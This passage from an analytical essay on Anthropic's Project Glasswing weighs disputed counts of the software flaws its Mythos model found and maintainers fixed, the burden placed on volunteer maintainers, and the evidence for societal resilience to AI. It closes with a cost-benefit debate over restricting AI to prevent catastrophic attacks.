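VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. Patrick Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but he agrees that the burden on maintainers is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and confirmed only six, all of low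 severity.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It might be, but we would also expect few to be exploited if defenders had fixed the important ones in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers would have found the same flaws without Anthropic's help.

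The public totals leave out what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, which may be the largest benefit. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that attackers would never again be able to use the 271 Firefox flaws. But in his response to the project's first results, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, but estimated that Mythos's ability to exploit them was about seven months ahead of the trend.

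If that estimate is right, the trend caught up in early November, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch. Anthropic itself had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, after nine weeks. The head start seems to have helped large companies that could fix their own software much more than it helped software that depends on volunteers. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access. Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still saw fixing the flaws as the main bottleneck.

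Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on who can use the best models may divert money from improving weak computer systems. Glasswing combined restricted access with repairs, so the two did not have to compete. The restriction allowed some time for repairs, but there were too few people to make full use of it.

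### How much evidence there is for resilience

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that efforts to make society resilient to AI were "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks were relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content were at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues also explain that companies and governments may spend too little on resilience because its benefits are spread across society, so whoever pays for it receives only a small part of them.

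Project Glasswing has since provided a partial test in cybersecurity, where defenders have decades of practice, can distribute repairs almost for free and can survive many failures. Repairs still lagged far behind despite these advantages. Resilience against biological attacks has had no comparable test, and defenders there would have fewer of the same advantages.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

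Better evidence could settle some of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think that practical obstacles will continue to stop most would-be attackers, while their critics expect AI to remove many of those obstacles. Trials of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work could narrow this disagreement, although they can't measure how many people want to cause a catastrophe. The speed of defence is easier to measure. Researchers can time how long hospitals take to install a patch, or run drills to see how quickly a health service detects an outbreak.

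Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose a restriction on AI costs $50 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by a tenth of a percentage point. The restriction saves 1,000 lives a year on average, at $50 million each, far more than governments normally pay to save a life. Some people would reject it for that reason, while others would accept it because they think a million deaths at once, with the collapse that might follow, are much worse than the same number spread over centuries.

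Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They also argue that a government should not justify restricting people's freedom with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are largely right about the estimates, which vary enormously between forecasters. But a government that declines to act is also deciding under uncertainty, and the people who would die in an attack have not agreed to take that risk either.
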